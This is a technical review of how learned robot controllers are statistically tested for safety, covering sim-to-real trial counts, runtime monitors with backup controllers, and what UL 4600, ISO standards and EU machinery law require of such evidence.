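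In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) train a controller on a small region, test it in simulation, enlarge the region and repeat. To pass each test, the controller must complete 459 trials without a failure, which establishes with 99% confidence that its failure rate is at most 1%. If it fails, they retrain it and restart the count. Restarting avoids mixing results from different controllers, but each attempt gives an unsafe controller a new chance to pass by luck. If ten unsafe controllers were tested, the chance that at least one passed could be almost 10%.

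The final regions were 6.14 times as large as a mathematically certified region for a pendulum on a cart, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The quadrotor's ratio is larger mainly because it has 12 state variables, while the pendulum and cart have four. Both ratios correspond to an average growth of about 57% along each axis.

The final controllers worked on real hardware, even in the wind from a large fan, but some early controllers that had passed the test on the smaller region failed in later deployment tests. One of the two early cart controllers could not stabilise the pendulum, and neither of the two early quadrotor controllers completed the course in a more detailed simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that a large verified region is essential for transfer to hardware. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that longer training made the controllers more robust. The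 hardware tests of the cart covered only three starting distances, far too few to estimate the share of a four-dimensional region where the controller fails.

*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that engineers can measure a conventional simulator's errors against real recordings, but a generative world model, which is a learned simulator, produces futures that were never recorded. Such a model is also reliable only for actions similar to those in its training data, and a new controller may take different ones.

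### Adding simulated trials to real ones

Simulations can still reduce the number of real trials needed if researchers run some starts both in simulation and on the real robot. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) average the results of many simulations, then add the average difference between real and simulated scores on the paired starts. Suppose the simulated robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 trials. On 60 paired starts, it succeeds 54 times and the real robot succeeds 48 times. The average difference is −10 percentage points, so the estimate for the real robot is 80%.

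The uncertainty then comes mostly from the correction. If real and simulated scores have the same variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, so simulation reduces the uncertainty only if ρ is above 0.5.

Badithela and colleagues tested this on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials per estimate and a confidence level of 90%. For one policy, the correlation was 0.72, and simulation saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59, and simulation saved just over 20%. When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the second policy's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but could not predict which trials from the easy positions would fail.

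A related technique, control variates, scales the simulated scores by a factor that reflects their correlation with the real scores. *Sim2Val* (2025) trains a model to predict the real score from the simulated one and features of the scenario, which can raise the correlation considerably. Badithela and colleagues found that when paired trials are few, the standard control-variate interval can contain the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

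Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, avoid pairing. For each possible value μ of the robot's average score, they keep a running number like the one in the sequential test from *Beyond Binary Success*, and they rule out every μ whose number reaches 20. After each real trial with score y, they multiply each number by 1 + λ(y − μ). They choose λ before the trial using a collection of simulators, giving more weight to those that have predicted the real scores well so far. A bad simulator leads to poor choices of λ and wider intervals, but the confidence level still holds.

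The tests used synthetic data, a mobile robot arm, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Compared with other valid methods, the method gave intervals about 10% narrower with up to ten real trials, 32% narrower with up to 30 and 52% narrower overall. Even a deliberately biased set of simulators narrowed the intervals by 23% on average, but with a spread of 60 percentage points, so it probably widened some of them. For the arm and the four-legged robot, the "simulators" were generic probability distributions rather than models of the robot.

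*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) applies a similar principle to controllers that keep changing. Each new version must pass a test on real data before the robot uses it, and the engineer can stop the test as soon as the version passes. A poor simulator increases the number of real trials needed but does not weaken the guarantee.

These savings apply to average scores. For a region where the robot almost never fails, simulation cannot reduce the 299 real trials unless the engineer assumes something about the simulator's accuracy. A robot that fails from 1% of starts still has a 13% chance of completing 200 trials without a failure, and an inaccurate simulator could show no failures either. A method that is valid with any simulator therefore can't rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence after 200 clean trials. Simulation is more useful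 earlier, for choosing which region to test and finding failures before real trials begin.

### Errors in the check itself

If the time limit is too short, the map can look worse than it is because slow successes count as failures, or look better than it is because late violations of a safety limit are missed. For the racing car in the table, the 99.9% safety level covers only one second of driving. Feng and colleagues also ran 30 trials of 25 seconds from inside the verified region, with the learned value function correcting another controller, and saw no collisions. If those starts were random, the upper limit on the failure rate over 25 seconds is 9.5%. An engineer can check whether the time limit is too short by plotting when failures occur. If they are still occurring near the end of the runs, longer runs would probably reveal more failures.

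Some starts in the region may be hard to set up on hardware, such as a pendulum far from upright and moving fast. If the team skips the hardest 10% of the region and sees no failures in 299 trials elsewhere, up to 10.9% of the whole region could still fail. The team should log every start it draws, including those it skips or replaces, and either report what it skipped or remove those states from the claim before testing.

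Trials from the same session share a battery charge, a calibration and often an operator, so their outcomes can be correlated. Suppose a team runs 300 trials in 30 sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.2. The 300 trials then give an estimate of the failure rate about as precise as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107 independent trials would. Failures clustered in a few sessions suggest such correlation, but this can't be seen if no trials fail. It is safer to spread the trials over many sessions and randomise their order.

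Inconsistent scoring can also hide failures. If an observer misses one failure in five, 299 trials without a recorded failure support an upper limit of 1.25% on the failure rate instead of 1%. A second person can score a sample of the recordings without seeing the first scores, and disagreements will show how reliable the scoring is. Scoring can also differ between robot and simulator. Badithela and colleagues gave a slipped grasp 0.25 points on the real arm, but in simulation they gave points only for a successful grasp or a completed task. Their correction removes the resulting bias, but the mismatch can still lower the correlation between real and simulated scores, so that simulation saves fewer real trials.

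Repeated real trials from the same start can end differently because of randomness in the policy or small changes in lighting and object position. The limit then applies to the probability of failure averaged over starts and repetitions.

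## Using the map in a safety claim about a learned controller

A tested map supports a safety claim only if the claim states the test conditions. Anyone who relies on a figure such as "99% safe" needs to know which network ran, where the robot started and how long each trial lasted.

Suppose an engineer has mapped a learned controller on the pendulum of Gross and colleagues and then run 299 new trials without a failure. The full claim could read as follows.

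*With network version 14 and a torque cap of 1.49 Nm, the controller brings this pendulum to rest within 5 degrees of upright in five seconds, and the pendulum never exceeds 8 radians per second. For starts drawn uniformly from region R, it fails less than 1% of the time, with 95% confidence, as long as the load, base and sensors stay as they were in the test.*

| Part of the claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
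| Controller version | a checksum of the network file, read before every trial |
| Region R | the map file, frozen before the first test trial |
| Distribution of starts | a log of every start drawn, including any the team skipped |
| Success within five seconds | recordings of angle and velocity, some of them scored twice |
| Failure bound and confidence | 299 fresh trials without a failure |
| Independent trials | sessions spread over several days, in random order |
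| Load, base and sensors | the weight of the arm, a level reading and calibration records |

The claim does not include the Gaussian process's confidence level, because the 1% limit comes only from the fresh trials. That limit still allows an average of up to two failures a day if the pendulum starts 200 times a day.

### Keeping the robot inside the region

The simplest way to apply the map is to let the robot start only if its measured state lies in R. But if the measured angle can be wrong by 1 degree and the velocity by 0.1 radians per second, the engineer should remove from R every state within those distances of its edge. For a pendulum at rest, the largest permitted angle would then drop from 30 degrees to 29 or less.

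This margin removes a larger share of the region as the number of dimensions grows. If it takes 5% of the width from each end of every axis, a box-shaped region keeps 81% of its volume in two dimensions, as for a pendulum, and 28% in twelve.

The engineer should shrink R before the test, because shrinking it afterward would weaken the bound. The test should then be run with the start check switched on, so that the trials include the measurement errors the robot will have in use.

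The map also provides a check while the robot is running. In a Morse graph, every arrow from a cell in a region of attraction leads to a cell in the same region. If the arrows are right and τ is one second, a pendulum that is in R now will be in R again one second later. If it isn't, either the map is wrong or the pendulum has changed, and the engineer should stop using the map until they know which.

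### Handing over to a backup controller

A pendulum near upright or a humanoid in mid-step can fall if its power is cut, so the Simplex architecture keeps a second controller ready. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems.

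The monitor can use a map of either the main controller or the backup. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026), the main controller has an operating region inside a larger safe region. The backup takes over when the state leaves the inner region and has to act before the state leaves the outer one. Other designs map only the backup. The learned controller can then do anything, as long as the monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

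In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) build the backup's region while the robot is driving. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a path. The backup is a path-following rule with an explicit formula and two settings, one that can recover from more states and one that drives faster.

Most of the computation happens beforehand. For each narrow range of path curvature, the software divides the possible sideways and heading errors into cells. It keeps a cell if every trajectory from it stays within 1 m of the path and enters a small stable region within 3.5 seconds. This takes about 100 minutes per setting on a laptop. On the road, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and keeps only the states that are safe for every curvature the robot may meet while recovering. On a gentle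 stretch, it doesn't need to apply the limits for sharp bends, so the learned controller can operate in more states.

Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicts where the learned controller's next command would take the robot. If at least one backup setting could recover from there, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the last approved setting takes over until the robot is back in the small stable region. The check took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at worst.

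In 4,000 simulated runs based on the same equations as the regions, looking one step ahead kept the robot within 1 m every time. The real robot has wheel slip and motor delays that the equations leave out. The table combines the results of the hardware tests on circular paths, in which the team injected faults into the main controller.

| Look-ahead | Backup interventions | Interventions with a deviation above 1 m | Largest deviation |
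|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 seconds | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 seconds | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof therefore did not apply to the robot, and the team restored safety by tuning the look-ahead, so the hardware result is statistical. If the 70 interventions were independent, the upper limit on the backup's failure rate would be 4.2% at 95% confidence. The interventions probably were not independent, since many came from the same runs.

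The team then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs on an outdoor track, the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path, and the backup intervened briefly about once per run. Jäger and colleagues write that the framework guarantees physical safety here. But on their own, three runs without a failure show only that the failure rate per run is below 63%.

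If the backup's region comes from trials instead of equations, the test should start from the states where the learned controller hands over to the backup. Uniform starts are not enough because the handover states matter most, as with the combined controllers for the car and the acrobot. Retraining the learned controller may change those states, even if the backup stays the same.

### Simulating ahead while the robot runs

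A monitor can also estimate a region of attraction while the robot is running. *Statistical Runtime Verification for Geometric Motion Planning* (Kehler, 2025) does this for a planner that steers by a fixed formula and can get stuck behind clusters of obstacles. The monitor simulates the planner from the robot's position and from random positions nearby. If the planner would get stuck from the robot's position but reach the goal from a nearby one, that nearby position becomes a temporary goal.

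In 100 simulated environments, a ground robot reached the goal 48% of the time without the monitor and 93% with it. But each check took so long that the simulation had to pause for it. A faster version simulates just over a third of each path and predicts the outcome, using a threshold from conformal prediction. This version could run once a second, which Kehler considers fast enough for real-time use, and with it the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

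Kehler also used the scenario approach to fit a continuous region to the simulated points, with a permitted risk of 20% and 100 samples. The faster version with this step added had a slightly lower checking rate and a success rate of 78%, and in some runs a wrong region made the robot take a detour. If the optimiser can freely choose all 55 coefficients of a degree-nine polynomial in two variables, the scenario formula gives almost no confidence at this risk with 100 samples, and 95% confidence would take about 330.

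The monitor checks only whether the robot will reach its goal, and leaves collision avoidance to the planner. It also depends on the simulator, so no predicted path would account for an obstacle missing from the simulation.

### What voids the claim

Retraining voids the pendulum claim, because the 299 trials tested version 14. Version 15 may succeed more often overall and still fail from states where version 14 succeeded. The engineer can keep R as a first guess but has to run new trials.

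A change in payload can void the claim even if the software stays the same. If the pendulum's mass increases by 10%, the torque from gravity when the arm is horizontal rises from 2.98 to 3.28 Nm. The motor can then lift the pendulum from rest only up to 27 degrees instead of 30, so any start at rest between those angles fails, even if the map marks it as a success. The robot can check for this before it starts by measuring the torque needed to hold the pendulum still at 10 degrees, which is 0.52 Nm with the original mass and 0.57 Nm with the heavier one.

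The floor also affects where the controller succeeds. If the base tilts by 2 degrees and the sensor measures the angle from the base, a 30-degree limit becomes 28 degrees on one side and 32 on the other. For a walking robot, a wet floor changes the friction under every step.

When a person pushes the pendulum and lets go, the controller in effect gets a new starting state. If that state lies in R, the controller will probably recover, but the 1% limit applies to starting states drawn uniformly from R, and pushes may more often put the pendulum in the part of R where the controller is most likely to fail. If the person keeps holding the pendulum, they become part of the dynamics, and none of the trials covered that case.

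Conditions that never varied during the test are the hardest to notice. If the battery was full in all 299 trials, the trials provide no evidence about how the controller performs on a low battery. The shirt-folding policy that failed all eight trials after a laboratory was reorganised shows how much an unrecorded condition can matter. Engineers can vary the conditions they suspect, or state in the claim the narrow range they tested, but they can't do either for a condition they haven't thought of.

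### Policies that follow images and instructions

Two numbers and the controller determine what the pendulum does next. No comparably short list of variables exists for a general-purpose policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. Its next movement may depend on the wording of the request, the lighting, an object at the edge of the picture or, if the policy has a memory, earlier images. A second red object in view made the ice-pouring policy of Vincent and colleagues fail most of the time, and few engineers would have thought to include such objects in the state.

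The mapping methods therefore don't extend to such a policy as a whole. Aladin and colleagues built latent maps from images, but each map covers one controller doing one task, with silhouettes as input and no instructions. An engineer could fix the instruction, the objects and the lighting and map the conditions that still vary, but the safety claim would cover only those fixed settings.

An engineer can still estimate a success rate, but only for a stated mix of scenes and instructions.

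Simplex can also work with a general-purpose policy, since its monitor needs only the state variables that matter to the backup. For an arm that stops before it hits someone, these might be the joint angles and speeds and the distance to the nearest person. Such a monitor can prevent a collision whatever the instruction was, but it cannot detect that the arm is putting a metal bowl into a microwave, because that hazard doesn't depend on the joint angles.

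### What standards and the law ask for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular application in a specified environment (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is UL's standard for building and assessing safety cases for products that operate without human supervision. The third edition, from March 2023, was still the latest in June 2026.

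The pendulum claim could be one piece of evidence in a safety case. The rest of the case would have to explain why a 1% failure rate is acceptable, what happens when the pendulum falls, and how anyone would notice that the claim no longer applies. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that the older standards for faults and functional shortcomings are insufficient for highly automated vehicles, partly because machine learning behaves probabilistically.

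Both parts of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, have new editions from 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the new Part 1 clarifies the requirements for functional safety, which concerns the parts of a control system that protect people. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach, so it does not cover a household humanoid. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that ISO had not yet published any of five texts meant to cover the safety of humanoid and legged robots.

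The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), which replaces the old machinery directive on 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to estimate each risk from the severity of the possible harm and its probability. A failure bound from testing could support the probability estimate. But manufacturers must first eliminate hazards through design where they can, then add protective measures, and finally warn users about the remaining risks, so a low failure rate doesn't excuse them from fitting a guard. The regulation also requires that errors in the control logic do not lead to hazardous situations, and it specifies no acceptable error rate.

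The regulation requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within their defined task and movement space, and their makers to keep records of safety-related decisions for a year. Cristal Standards (2025) points out that the regulation does not define the term technically, so it is unclear whether it covers a network that stops learning before sale. The law firm Gowling WLG, in *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), reads the term broadly and expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need certification by an independent body. On that reading, the map itself could need certification if a Gaussian process determines when the backup takes over, because machine learning would then be performing a safety function.

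Any retraining invalidates the 299 trials, but the law requires a new assessment only after a "substantial" modification. A modification is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it, it adds a hazard or raises a risk, and it makes significant new protective measures necessary. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body* warns that a company that fine-tunes a robot's model can become the manufacturer under the law.

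The rules on AI in machinery are still changing. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose high-risk requirements apply directly. The European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects this to spare manufacturers a second assessment. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that workers will have no equivalent AI-specific protection until those requirements apply.

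UL 4600 and the Machinery Regulation thus allow statistical evidence, but a failure bound alone would not satisfy either. None of the mapping papers discussed above reports that a regulator or certifier accepted a region-of-attraction map in a safety case. Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so an accepted but unpublished example may exist.

### Can trials support very low failure rates?

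*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, makes the best-known argument that trials alone cannot show a controller is safe. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If the software were updated during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

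The same problem arises with industrial machinery. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, sets performance levels by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d, which is common for robots, requires a probability below one in a million. Showing that by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years on one robot, whereas the 299 pendulum trials add up to 25 minutes.

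Those who combine trials with other safeguards reply that no single test has to support the whole claim. Suppose one test shows that the learned controller needs its backup in less than 1% of runs, and another shows that the backup fails in less than 1% of handovers. Together, these results limit the overall failure rate to 0.01%. Each test needs 368 clean trials for 97.5% confidence, so 736 trials give at least 95% confidence in both results. Testing the combined system directly would take 29,956 clean trials for 95% confidence.

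The calculation is valid only if the handovers in the second test are like those that occur in use. If the learned controller needed its backup in 1% of runs, collecting 368 natural handovers would take about 36,800 runs, more than the direct test requires. The engineer therefore has to cause handovers deliberately, as Jäger and colleagues did by injecting faults, and argue that they resemble natural ones. Critics can fairly object that the safety claim then depends more on this argument than on the 736 trials.

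Design limits avoid some of this difficulty by reducing the harm a failure can do. A pendulum that falls freely from upright releases about 6 joules, and its mass passes the lowest point at 4.2 metres per second. That could hurt someone standing next to it. If the pendulum is behind a sturdy guard, the only consequence of the same fall is the time it takes to start again, and a 1% failure rate may be acceptable.

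No guard can enclose a robot that works among people, so its safety depends more on the monitor and the backup. Both can fail at the same time as the learned controller if they share a part with it. If all three read the same angle sensor and it slips by 10 degrees, the learned controller steers toward the wrong position, the monitor detects nothing unusual, and the backup would make the same mistake. Giving the monitor its own sensor would expose that fault, but the engineer still has to look for every other shared part.
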